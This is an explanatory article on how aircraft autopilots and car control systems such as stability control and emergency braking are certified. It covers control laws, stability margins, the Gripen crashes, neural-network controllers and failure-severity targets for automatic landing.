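# How aircraft autopilots and vehicle control systems are certified, and what carries over to learned systems

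## What automatic controllers do and who approves them

An automatic controller measures a quantity, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's height, compares it with a target value and moves part of the machine to reduce the difference. Aircraft have carried such devices since the 1910s, and a modern car has several. A fault in one can kill people, so governments regulate how they enter service. Before an aircraft product enters service, an authority must certify that it meets the safety rules. The procedure for cars depends on the country. In much of the world an authority approves the design before sale, while in the United States the manufacturer declares that the car complies and the regulator checks afterwards.

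These procedures developed around machines and programs that engineers had designed part by part. Manufacturers now want to use neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, wrote in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that conventional safety techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the system, and that such explanations do not extend readily to a system that learned its task.

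### Feedback

One way to hold a car at 100 km/h is to work out the right pedal position for a flat road and leave the pedal there. On a hill the car slows down and nothing corrects it. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, calls this open-loop control and contrasts it with feedback, which means comparing the actual result with the desired one and acting on the difference. Cruise control works by feedback. In its simplest form it computes

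pedal position = flat-road position + K × (set speed − measured speed)

where K, the gain, fixes how strongly the controller reacts. If K is 2 percent of pedal travel per km/h and a hill pulls the car down to 97 km/h, the controller adds 6 percent. It needs no information about the hill. A formula like this is a control law: it turns a measured error into a command to a control surface, engine, brake or steering.

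The American Automatic Control Council's *What is Automatic Control?* breaks any such loop into a sensor (here the speedometer), an algorithm, something to adjust (the pedal), the links that carry signals between them, and the wanted value, or set point. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, warns that feedback can make a system unstable and can carry sensor noise into the machine's motion. A driver who reacts too hard and too late to every change of speed makes the car surge back and forth. A badly chosen gain does the same, so designers calculate stability margins.

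### The layers of an airliner's automation

An airliner uses several control loops, one inside another. The inner loops hold attitude, the angles at which the nose points up or down and the wings bank. The outer loops hold heading, height or a path through the air by setting the attitude that the inner loops must achieve. *Successive loop closure*, a set of design notes, gives an example in which an inner loop holds the roll angle, an outer loop holds the course, and the designer chooses how much faster the inner loop responds. The difference has to be large, because the aircraft should already have settled at one bank angle before the outer loop commands a new one.

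A turn shows how the layers work together. The pilot sets a heading of 270 degrees with a knob. According to *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter in an FAA handbook for pilots, the computing part of the system, called the flight director, uses the current heading and bank to work out the direction and size of the turn and selects a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. Electric actuators called servos then move the control surfaces. The pilot can also let a flight management system choose the headings. This computer stores the route as a series of waypoints and steps from each one to the next.

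For approval purposes, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) treats the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust control as one flight guidance system. The system includes their sensors, computers, servos, wiring and cockpit indications, but not route planning.

Fly-by-wire is a separate layer from the autopilot and stays active when the pilot flies by hand. On older aircraft, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move. In the normal mode of a modern Airbus, these computers also keep the aircraft within limits that the pilot cannot override with the stick.

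### From Sperry's gyroscope to automatic landing

The Sperry Corporation built the first autopilot in 1912. Its spinning gyroscope kept the same orientation as the aircraft moved, which gave the autopilot a fixed reference. The autopilot moved the elevators and rudder hydraulically to hold the aircraft straight and level. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated it near Paris in 1914 by flying past spectators with both hands visibly off the controls. Hirschman's *Autopilot* (2022) likens its original purpose to that of cruise control because it relieved the pilot of a tiring chore. Airliner crews still often engage the autopilot shortly after takeoff and disengage it on final approach.

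Landing is harder because the room for error shrinks as the aircraft descends. On the usual three-degree approach path, an aircraft 300 feet up is nearly 6,000 feet from touchdown. A sideways correction that takes ten seconds at 180 knots uses about 3,000 feet. At 100 feet up, the aircraft has under 2,000 feet left, which is too little to complete the correction.

Fog made blind landing a pressing problem in Britain, and the government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit just after the Second World War. McManus, writing from the manufacturer's side in *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*, recalled that the unit showed a standard autopilot could land an aircraft if engineers extended it with a radio altimeter and automatic throttle. *Blind Landing*, by the unit's superintendent, Charnley, describes how the aircraft followed a radio beam down the approach, then switched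 to a magnetic cable on the ground and the radio altimeter for more accurate guidance over the last stretch. By October 1958 the unit had made more than 2,000 automatic landings.

Automatic landing entered airline service in steps. The FAA had certified a system for the Boeing 707 by February 1965, according to *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965). On 10 June that year, a Hawker Siddeley Trident carrying eighty passengers landed at Heathrow. The trade notice *Ear-to-ground* (1965) describes this as an "Autoflare" landing, in which the automatic system raises the nose just before touchdown while a pilot still steers, though later accounts sometimes call it the first fully automatic landing with passengers aboard. The British Air Registration Board had approved Autoflare one week earlier. Automating the whole landing took longer. The French Caravelle received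 the first certification for Category III, the class of landings in the poorest visibility, in December 1968.

Automatic landings today still rely on radio beams. The instrument landing system (ILS) has two sets of transmitters on the ground. One, the localizer, stands beyond the far end of the runway and marks the centreline. The other stands beside the runway near the touchdown point and marks the glide path. Each transmits two overlapping beams that carry different tones, and the aircraft's receiver compares the strengths of the tones. They are equal on the correct path, and any difference between them provides the error signal for the control law. The glide-path signal stops being useful close to the ground, so the radio altimeter takes over vertical guidance and triggers the flare, the final raising of the nose, at about 50 feet. The autopilot can keep using the localizer to steer the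 aircraft along the runway after touchdown.

Suppose a manufacturer wants the same airliner to land at runways without an ILS. A neural network estimates the runway's position from each image taken by a forward-facing camera, and a short calculation converts that estimate into the same two errors, sideways and vertical. The control law, servos and aircraft can stay the same. Only the source of the measurement changes, and this causes most of the difficulty with certification.

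Cars have their own versions of these loops:

- Electronic stability control compares the path the driver is steering with the car's measured rotation, and brakes individual wheels when the two disagree.
- Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and a set gap behind a slower vehicle.
- Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when its sensors indicate an imminent collision and the driver has not braked enough.
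- Lane keeping steers the car back when it drifts towards the lane markings.

Stability control needs only measurements of steering, wheel speed and the car's motion, while lane keeping needs software that finds lane markings in camera images. Many cars on sale already use a neural network to find them.

### In what sense these systems decide

Automatic emergency braking takes a fraction of a second to choose whether to brake, and nobody confirms the choice. The flight director selects a bank angle. If deciding means picking one of several actions according to circumstances, machines have been deciding for decades.

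Automatic controllers act within rules that people fixed beforehand and towards goals that people set, and they do not check whether either is appropriate. According to the FAA's handbook chapter, an autopilot in heading mode does not follow the programmed route and holds the selected heading "until fuel starvation". If the pilot of a light aircraft commands a climb steeper than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will raise the nose until the wing stalls. For airliners, US law requires some means of keeping the flight guidance system from guiding the aircraft to an unsafe speed, a rule added after people noticed the hazard.

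In its roadmap, the FAA asks its own staff and the industry not to describe artificial intelligence in human terms, and writes that AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". When automation takes over a task from a person, responsibility for the result moves from the operator to the system's designer, not to the machine.

### Deterministic and learned behaviour

Whether a controller is deterministic does not depend on whether its behaviour is learned. A system is deterministic if the same inputs, starting from the same internal state, always produce the same outputs. Its behaviour is learned if it comes from training on data instead of from rules that engineers wrote. Once training ends and the developer freezes a neural network, its numbers no longer change, so on hardware that performs the arithmetic in a fixed order, the same image always yields the same estimate.

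The FAA separates "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. Each new version of learned AI can be assessed before anyone flies it. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic, since it changes in service and nobody can assess every version. Learned AI is already used in aviation. The FAA's example is ACAS X, the newest standard for airborne collision avoidance, which uses risk models developed through machine learning in place of the previous generation's hand-built scenarios.

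The camera-based landing function differs from the beam-following version in that nobody specified its behaviour. In the beam-following version, an engineer can start from a requirement about holding the glide path, derive a requirement on the control law, and point to the code that implements it and the tests of that code. This documented chain is called traceability. The camera version still starts from a requirement, such as locating the runway within so many metres, but a network with thousands of weights or more implements it. No engineer can derive an individual weight from the requirement or explain what it contributes. According to the roadmap, analysts who list the ways a part can fail may also be unable to identify a network's anomalous behaviour at all. Determinism helps little, because it guarantees only the same answer to the same image, and an aircraft never meets the same image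 twice.

### Three approval regimes

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show the aviation authority that the design complies with the rules. The authority is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The manufacturer agrees early on a plan for showing compliance, then carries it out with some mix of analysis, laboratory tests, simulator sessions and test flights. If the evidence is satisfactory, the authority issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Significant changes require further approval, and the FAA states that an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can incorporate AI. EASA also sorts AI applications into levels by how much they take over from people.

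Most large car markets outside North America use type approval, in which an authority approves the design of a vehicle or system before it is sold. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a manufacturer can submit a system, such as emergency braking, to the authority of one participating country. A technical service runs the tests required by the relevant UN regulation. The authority grants or refuses approval and checks that the factory can keep building systems that match the one tested. Other countries that apply the same regulation accept the result. The UN forum that develops these regulations also produced the 2026 rules for driverless vehicles.

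The United States relies on self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. NHTSA "does not approve vehicles before they are manufactured" (Congressional Research Service, 2021), but it can order recalls. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency's compliance office selects vehicles each year, buys them from ordinary dealers and has contract laboratories test them. An apparent failure starts an investigation in which the manufacturer can examine the car and the data. If the evidence confirms the failure and no recall follows, the case can go to the agency's lawyers, a public hearing and a final ruling.

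The American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' group, considers the word "self-certification" misleading because the government tests cars and requires manufacturers to report problems. NHTSA does test cars, but the cars it tests are already on sale, and the agency itself uses the word.

The larger weakness is that a manufacturer can certify compliance only with standards that exist. The list in NHTSA's document, revised in March 2013, includes brake hoses and motorcycle helmets but has no entry for automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. The Congressional Research Service (2017) described how NHTSA had turned to voluntary agreements with manufacturers to speed up such technologies, and the agency did not issue a standard for automatic emergency braking until 2024. Where no standard covers a function, NHTSA can still act on defects. According to an NHTSA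 handbook, manufacturers must report and remedy a safety-related defect whether or not the car breaks a standard. But this power applies after the defect has come to light, often through crashes.

### Law, means of compliance and industry standard

The legally binding rules for manufacturers are usually short. For airliner autopilots in the United States, the rule is section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations, which is a few pages long. One paragraph requires that each pilot get a timely visible and audible warning when the autopilot disengages, distinct from every other cockpit warning, but the regulation does not specify how long the sound should last.

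The FAA gives such details in its 2014 advisory circular on flight guidance systems. The sound should last long enough for the pilots to hear and recognise it, for instance until one of them presses the disengagement button, but should not distract the crew. The circular describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, so a manufacturer may propose another method. If the FAA becomes convinced that a design that follows the circular would still break the law, it can ask for more evidence or a different design.

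Industry standards supply the engineering procedures. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, publishes DO-178C on airborne software, and the engineering society SAE publishes guidelines for developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety. These documents have no legal force of their own, but an authority can recognise one as a means of compliance, as the FAA has done with DO-178C. Nearly everyone then follows it, because developing and defending an alternative costs more.

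For learned components, the gap is much more in the methods for showing compliance than in the law. The rules on aircraft systems specify results, requiring that equipment perform its intended function and that its failures not create an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects those rules to be adequate for a frozen neural network, but says the existing guidance on software and complex hardware is not, because that guidance depends on traceability. The FAA likewise says in *Technical Discipline*, its page on machine learning, that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". A company that wants to certify the camera-based landing function therefore knows what the law requires but has no generally accepted way to show that it has met those requirements.

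In its roadmap, the FAA proposed working project by project, with issue papers for each, and acknowledged that uncertainty about which methods are acceptable is a barrier to entering the market. It wants companies to start with experimental aircraft and small drones, and with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. By contrast, a failure while automatically landing a full airliner in fog could have some of the most severe effects.

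## Design a control law whose behaviour can be calculated

A cruise control with a single gain never quite holds its speed on a hill. It adds pedal only while an error remains, so the car in the earlier example stays at 97 km/h until the road levels out. Engineers call this response proportional action and usually add two more terms:

command = K_P × error + K_I × accumulated error + K_D × rate of change of error

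The middle term, integral action, keeps a running total of the error, so the pedal command keeps growing until even a small shortfall is gone. The last term, derivative action, reduces overshoot by easing the command when the error is already shrinking fast. Integral action responds late, however. Derivative action amplifies sensor noise, so many designs measure a rate directly instead of computing it from the error. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) describes such a law on the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic research aircraft. Proportional and integral terms act on the g-force that the pilot commands, and feedback of the measured pitch rate supplies the damping.

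One set of gains rarely suits a whole flight. At twice the speed, the same elevator movement produces about four times the force, so gains that work on approach would be far too strong in cruise. Designers therefore use gain scheduling: they calculate gains for many combinations of speed, height and weight, and the flight computer interpolates between them. For the X-59, engineers derived a separate linear model, in which doubling a small input doubles the response, for each of 1,303 flight conditions.

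Commands also need limits. Suppose an autopilot holds height with the law

climb-rate command = k × (target height − height)

and k is 0.1 per second. An aircraft 100 feet low gets a command to climb at 10 feet per second, or 600 feet per minute. If it is 5,000 feet low, the same formula demands 30,000 feet per minute, which no airliner can achieve. The designer caps the command, and must also stop any integral term from accumulating while the cap applies, or the aircraft will sail past its target before the total unwinds.

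For a climb that long, the autopilot uses a different law and switches to the height law near the target. Each switch needs a condition that triggers it, and the new law's first command must match the old law's last one so that the aircraft does not lurch. Pilots can also misread which law is active.

### An automatic landing, mode by mode

The aircraft first flies a heading that crosses the localizer beam at an angle, with the localizer mode armed but not yet steering. The computer monitors the aircraft's distance from the beam and its closing speed. Capture begins when the remaining distance is just enough for the turn. The autopilot then tracks the beam by commanding bank in proportion to the deviation, with a rate term to prevent weaving and an integral term to cancel a steady crosswind.

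The receiver measures an angle, so an aircraft 50 feet off the centreline gets twice the error signal at half the distance from the transmitter. This would double the loop's gain, so the autopilot lowers its own gain as the aircraft comes closer.

Glide-path capture usually starts in level flight below the beam. When the aircraft reaches the beam, the autopilot lowers the nose to follow it down. The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) specification, MIL-DTL-9490E, shows how precisely engineers can state the requirements for this manoeuvre. For a capture from below in still air, more than 800 feet above the transmitter, *MIL-DTL-9490E* allows an overshoot of up to 0.16 degrees and requires a damping ratio of at least 0.085. That damping requirement is lenient, since it lets each swing across the beam be about three-quarters the size of the one before.

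At about 50 feet the flare begins. An airliner flying at 140 knots down a three-degree path sinks at 12.4 feet per second, and a simple flare law reduces that as the ground approaches:

sink-rate command = 2 ft/s + height ÷ 4.8 s

At 50 feet the formula gives 12.4 feet per second, so the command does not jump when the flare mode takes over. It gives 6.2 at 20 feet and 2 at the ground. An aircraft that followed the command exactly would touch down after 8.8 seconds. One that responded with a one-second lag would touch down after 6.8 seconds, about 460 feet earlier along the runway, sinking at 2.8 feet per second. The designer can calculate this on paper and compensate, for instance by starting the flare higher.

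Meanwhile the automatic throttle reduces thrust, and the autopilot uses the rudder to line the nose up with the runway if a crosswind has kept it pointing to one side. After touchdown, the rollout mode uses the rudder and nosewheel to follow the localizer.

### How much delay and error a loop can take

The height law shows how designers choose a gain. Assume the aircraft's climb rate follows the command with a one-second lag. With the gain k at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 100 feet low halves its error in about 7 seconds and never overshoots. With k at 1 per second, it reaches the target in 2.4 seconds and overshoots by 16 feet, but this calculation ignores limits on climb rate, and the initial command is 6,000 feet per minute. *MIL-DTL-9490E* requires a military autopilot in level flight below 30,000 feet to hold height within 30 feet, so a designer may be tempted to choose the higher gain.

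The drawback is a lower tolerance for delay. Sensors, filters, computers and actuators make each correction arrive late. For a steady oscillation, engineers measure this delay in degrees, where 360 degrees is one full cycle. A correction that arrives 180 degrees late pushes with the swing instead of against it, and if the correction is large enough, the oscillation grows.

The phase margin is the extra lateness that would bring the loop to this point, measured at the frequency where a swing returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop became unstable, measured at the frequency where the lateness is 180 degrees. Engineers express the gain margin in decibels, and 6 dB is a factor of about two.

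In the height loop, turning climb rate into height always costs 90 degrees. The one-second lag costs more the faster the oscillation.

| | k = 0.1 per second | k = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the critical oscillation | 63 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Lateness from the one-second lag | 6° | 38° |
| Phase margin | 180° − 90° − 6° = 84° | 180° − 90° − 38° = 52° |
| Extra delay the loop tolerates | about 15 seconds | about 1.15 seconds |

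Raising the gain tenfold cuts the delay the loop can tolerate by a factor of thirteen. The gain margin is infinite in both columns because the phase lag in this model never reaches 180 degrees. No real aircraft has an infinite gain margin, so the model is too simple. Adding half a second of delay makes it more realistic and gives a gain margin of 6.6 dB and a phase margin of 29 degrees at k = 1.

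The customary minimums in flight control are a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees. Grauer takes these figures from MIL-F-9490D, a 1975 US military specification that MIL-DTL-9490E replaced in 2008. The Department of Defense now directs new designs to AS94900, a successor from SAE. The loop with half a second of delay meets the gain minimum but not the phase minimum, so the designer would have to lower k to about 0.6.

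The two margins cover separate errors, such as a wrong estimate of the aircraft's inertia or a delay that the model left out. Grauer points out that a loop can have good margins and still not tolerate both errors at once, so engineers also calculate a combined measure.

Some aircraft cannot meet the customary stability margins. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992, would diverge in pitch without its computers, and it needed relief from the specification. At Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, its linear model had a phase margin of 35 degrees, so it could tolerate only 43 milliseconds of extra delay before becoming unstable. Its gain could rise by only 5 dB or fall by 6.8 dB. The gain had a lower limit because an unstable aircraft also diverges with too little feedback.

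Better tuning could not have removed this limit. A theorem by Hendrik Bode implies that feedback which suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others, and this trade-off is worse for an unstable aircraft. The control engineer Gunter Stein recalled that X-29 design teams argued for years about who was doing something wrong before they understood this. Stein (2003) wrote that most dangerous uses of automatic control involve systems that diverge too violently for a person to control by hand.

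### Stability control compares the car with a model

Electronic stability control also depends on a calculation, this time of how the car ought to be turning. A simple vehicle model gives the expected yaw rate, the speed at which the car rotates about its vertical axis:

expected yaw rate = speed × steering angle ÷ (wheelbase + c × speed²)

Here c describes how much the car's turn widens as it goes faster. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and c of 0.003, travelling at 90 km/h with its front wheels turned 2 degrees, the model gives a turning rate of about 11 degrees per second. On ice the tyres might support only 4.5 degrees per second, so the software also caps the expected rate according to its estimate of the available grip.

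If the gyroscope measures 18 degrees per second on a dry road, the rear of the car is sliding outwards, which NHTSA calls spin-out. Braking the outer front wheel turns the car back. If it measures 5 degrees per second, the front is sliding wide, which NHTSA calls plow-out, and braking the inner rear wheel helps the car turn. NHTSA notes that drivers often do not realise the system has activated. Most loss-of-control crashes end with the car leaving the road, where it is much more likely to roll over.

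NHTSA's rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) made this behaviour a measurable requirement. In the test, a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other. One second after the steering stops, the yaw rate must be no more than 35 percent of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20 percent, according to a summary by the simulation company CarSim. The standard has applied to new light vehicles since September 2011.

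In US crash data from 2013 to 2015, vehicles with stability control were 51.6 percent less likely than comparable vehicles without it to be in a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover.

### The Gripen crashes

Phase and gain margins describe only small movements, because an actuator can move a control surface only so fast. When a command exceeds that rate, the surface falls behind. If a surface can move at most 10 degrees per second and a pilot is correcting a swing that repeats about every two seconds, the surface can follow movements of up to about 3 degrees each way with little extra delay. If the pilot commands much larger movements, the surface spends most of each cycle at full speed and reverses long after the stick does.

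The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) explains why test pilots compare this to a cliff. A backup control system for the F-14 fighter cut the speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. During trials of the system, a crew approached a tanker in careful steps. Handling was excellent to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket, but on contact the aircraft pitched and rolled out of control. In a later attempt, the pilot's stick movements tripled in the last seconds before contact.

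Sweden lost two JAS 39 Gripen fighters to control-system faults of this general kind. The aircraft is unstable in pitch, so its computers always need some of the control surfaces' movement to stabilise it, and the pilot steers with the same surfaces. On 2 February 1989 the first prototype began to swing during a landing, left the runway and tumbled. According to *The Gripen*, a history of the aircraft from the Aeroseum museum, the pilot, Lars Rådeström, and the control system had come to work against each other. Rådeström survived with a broken arm.

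Rådeström was also flying on 8 August 1993, at a public display over central Stockholm. Coming out of a slow left turn, he briefly pushed the stick fully right to level the wings. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft rolled about 20 degrees too far. He corrected, but the aircraft responded late, so each further correction made the oscillation worse. The National Research Council gives the effective delay between stick and pitch response as under 100 milliseconds before the surfaces reached their maximum speed and around 800 afterwards. SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) states that the pitch oscillation became uncontrollable within about 2.5 seconds. Rådeström ejected, and the aircraft fell on an island beside a bridge. About fifteen people reported injuries, most of them minor.

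The cockpit had a warning for saturated control surfaces, but it came on after Rådeström had lost control, partly because engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay affected each one. Rådeström had exceeded the air display's limits on height and angle of attack, but SHK attributed the crash to an imbalance in the control system, which let a pilot command more than the surfaces could deliver.

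The manufacturer, Saab, already knew that the aircraft could pitch up out of control. It judged the margin sufficient because it believed no pilot would make the stick movements that would cause this, and it left the behaviour out of the pilot's manual. SHK considered the judgement reasonable but thought the available data on saturated surfaces should have prompted a deeper analysis. Those data came from simulators, where pilots moved the stick more gently. One test pilot's stick activity on landing measured 24 in flight and 7 in the simulator.

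Saab corrected the problem by changing the control law. Flight International reported that the new software contained 11 filters that limited stick commands as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, which removed the growing delay.

SHK also found that the control laws were so complex that reviewers had trouble fully understanding them, even though engineers had written every line. Writing a control law by hand makes its behaviour predictable only if somebody calculates that behaviour for the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, including large commands and a startled pilot.

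### Neural networks inside the loop

The camera-based landing function keeps its hand-written control law, so the margins still apply and become requirements on the network. Suppose the camera supplies the height error in the earlier loop, with k at 1. If the network takes 0.2 seconds to process an image, the delay reduces the phase margin by 9 degrees. If it overestimates every error by 30 percent, it raises the loop's gain by 2.3 dB. The margins do not protect against a constant offset. If the network always places the runway five metres too far left, the loop will remain stable but guide the aircraft to a line five metres left of the centre.

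A network that replaces the control law has no fixed gain. Engineers can calculate margins for small movements around one flight condition, but the network may react differently under slightly different conditions, so they also need a method that covers large movements.

A Lyapunov function is one such method. It assigns each state of the aircraft a number, rather like an energy, that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the number always falls, the aircraft must end up at the target. For the height loop with its one-second lag, a suitable function is

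V = k × (height error)² + (climb rate)²

From the equations, V changes at a rate of −2 × (climb rate)², so it never increases, and the aircraft can come to rest only at the target height. If a network replaces the multiplication by k, a similar proof works with a modified first term. That proof mainly requires checking that the network commands a climb whenever the aircraft is below the target height and a descent whenever it is above it.

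The proof holds only for the model it uses. It also succeeds at k = 100, where an extra delay of 10 milliseconds would make the loop unstable. A useful proof has to include delays, actuator limits and errors in the aircraft model, which make V too hard to guess by hand. Researchers instead train a second network to serve as V and use a program to check the conditions throughout a region of states.

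Reachable-set analysis calculates where the aircraft could end up from a range of starting states. This is easy for the flare law with its one-second lag, where aircraft that cross 50 feet sinking at 11 to 14 feet per second all touch down at about 2.8 feet per second. For a neural controller, software bounds every command the network could give across a small block of states, bounds the resulting motion over a short time step, and repeats. The bounds are deliberately pessimistic, so they widen with each step, and the number of blocks multiplies with each added variable. Proofs about networks that interpret images or make decisions use related methods and face further difficulties.

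Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a crewed aircraft with a control law that combined a conventional model of the aircraft with a neural network that kept learning in flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the control law behaved unpredictably in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009 NASA began a successor project whose aims included simpler, more intuitive adaptive laws and thorough verification.

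Recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error in a simulator and then stays fixed. Much of this work has been tested only in simulation. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trained a path-following controller for a small drone to tolerate errors in the aircraft model, and left flight tests to future work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026) trained a network to recover a simulated aircraft from a spin.

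*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) went further and tested its controller in flight on a small aircraft built to intercept others. Early flights were hard to interpret because a miss could come from either the controller or the camera system that tracked the target. To rule out the camera system, the team gave the controller virtual targets, which were stationary for six engagements and moving for the next eight. The aircraft flew much as it had in simulation until it passed the target. Training runs had ended when the aircraft reached the target, but the real flights continued, and the controller sometimes manoeuvred aggressively to get the target back in view. Its training had not covered this situation, and the fourteen successful approaches provide no equivalent of a phase margin for it.

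*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) limits the network to adding corrections to a conventional control law, which does the basic flying. It argues that engineers who already have a usable model of the aircraft can design a stabilising controller directly, and that making a network learn the same thing only adds a problem. A safety filter changes any command that would break set limits. The filter complicates training, because the network then learns from the results of commands it did not produce.

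## Classify the ways the function can fail and set the safety target

Before engineers choose the sensors and computers for an automatic landing system, they need to know how reliable the function has to be. For airliners, section 25.1309 of the US regulations and its European counterpart, CS 25.1309, require failure conditions with worse effects to be rarer. The FAA's advisory circular on this rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), recommends starting with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list what the system has to do and ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked incorrectly or started unintentionally.

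The flare, for example, can fail in several ways. If it never starts, the aircraft hits the runway sinking at about 12 feet per second. If it malfunctions, the aircraft may level off too high, then drop or float far down the runway. If it starts at 400 feet, the nose rises and the automatic throttle cuts the thrust while the aircraft is still well short of the runway. For each case, the engineers note the phase of flight, the weather, what the pilots would see or hear, and the effect. They also consider combined failures, because losing two functions at once can be much worse than losing either one.

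They then place each effect in one of five classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, pilots too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
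| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

A catastrophic failure condition must also never result from a single failure, however improbable that failure is.

A failure's severity class depends partly on whether the pilots can handle it. The FAA lets a manufacturer take credit for a pilot's corrective action if the action requires no exceptional skill or strength and does not interfere with other safety tasks. A failure that would destroy the aircraft if it went unnoticed may therefore be classified as only major when the crew gets a clear warning and enough time to respond.

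### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to do no worse, which meant that all system failures together could cause at most one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

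Checking that total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft numerically. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The older European guidance in *AMJ 25.1309* calls the figure of 100 an arbitrary assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built to it have proved acceptably safe in service, but does not treat it as a forecast of accidents.

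A catastrophic failure condition must not be expected to occur during the whole life of all aircraft of a type. Meeting the numerical limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour does not always ensure this. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they accumulate 375 million hours, and a condition at this limit has about a 31 percent chance of occurring at least once. The FAA therefore treats a calculated 10⁻⁹ as only part of the evidence, and the calculation is not enough to justify a design if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

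### The target for an automatic landing

Suppose the guidance shifts 30 metres to one side at 80 feet, in fog, with no warning. A typical large runway is 45 metres wide, so an aircraft that follows the guidance will touch down on the grass about ten seconds later. The pilots may not see the ground in time to prevent it. The manufacturer would have to agree the grades with the authority, but a first assessment of the guidance function might look like this.

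| Failure condition | What the pilots can do | Grade | Limit per landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance stops at 1,000 feet, with a warning | Climb away, or land by hand if they can see the runway | Minor | 10⁻³ |
| Guidance stops at 100 feet in fog, with a warning | Climb away at once | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Flare starts at 400 feet | Lower the nose and add thrust, if they recognise the fault | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
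| Guidance stops at 100 feet in fog, without a warning | Probably nothing in time | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Guidance is wrong at 100 feet in fog, and nobody notices | Nothing | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

These limits apply per landing, although the rule's figures are per flight hour. When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA does not let the manufacturer average the risk over the rest of the flight. For example, an hourly limit of 10⁻⁹ does not permit a landing failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ on a five-hour flight.

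The FAA normally expects the analysis to assign a probability of 1 to weather in which the aircraft is designed to land. The manufacturer therefore cannot use the rarity of fog to justify less reliable equipment. If one landing in a hundred took place in fog, doing so would relax the requirement on the equipment from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷.

A warning can lower a failure's grade, but the warning can fail too. If guidance stops once in 100,000 landings, the warning can be out of order on at most one landing in 10,000 to keep the chance of losing guidance without a warning to one in a billion (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹). Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the two failures are independent. Engineers use fault trees to extend the calculation to whole systems.

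A broken warning is also hard to discover, because it isn't needed until the guidance fails. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that rewrote section 25.1309, the FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations had allowed it to certify an aircraft in which one hidden failure plus one other failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit how long the rest can persist.

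### From severity to design assurance level

Engineers can measure the rate at which sensors wear out, but a mistake in a requirement or a program has no comparable rate because it is present in every aircraft from the first day and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions occur. Engineers can test simple equipment exhaustively, but a flight computer has too many states for that. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the possible effects determines how rigorous this work must be, and the design assurance level (DAL) expresses the required rigor as a letter from A to E.

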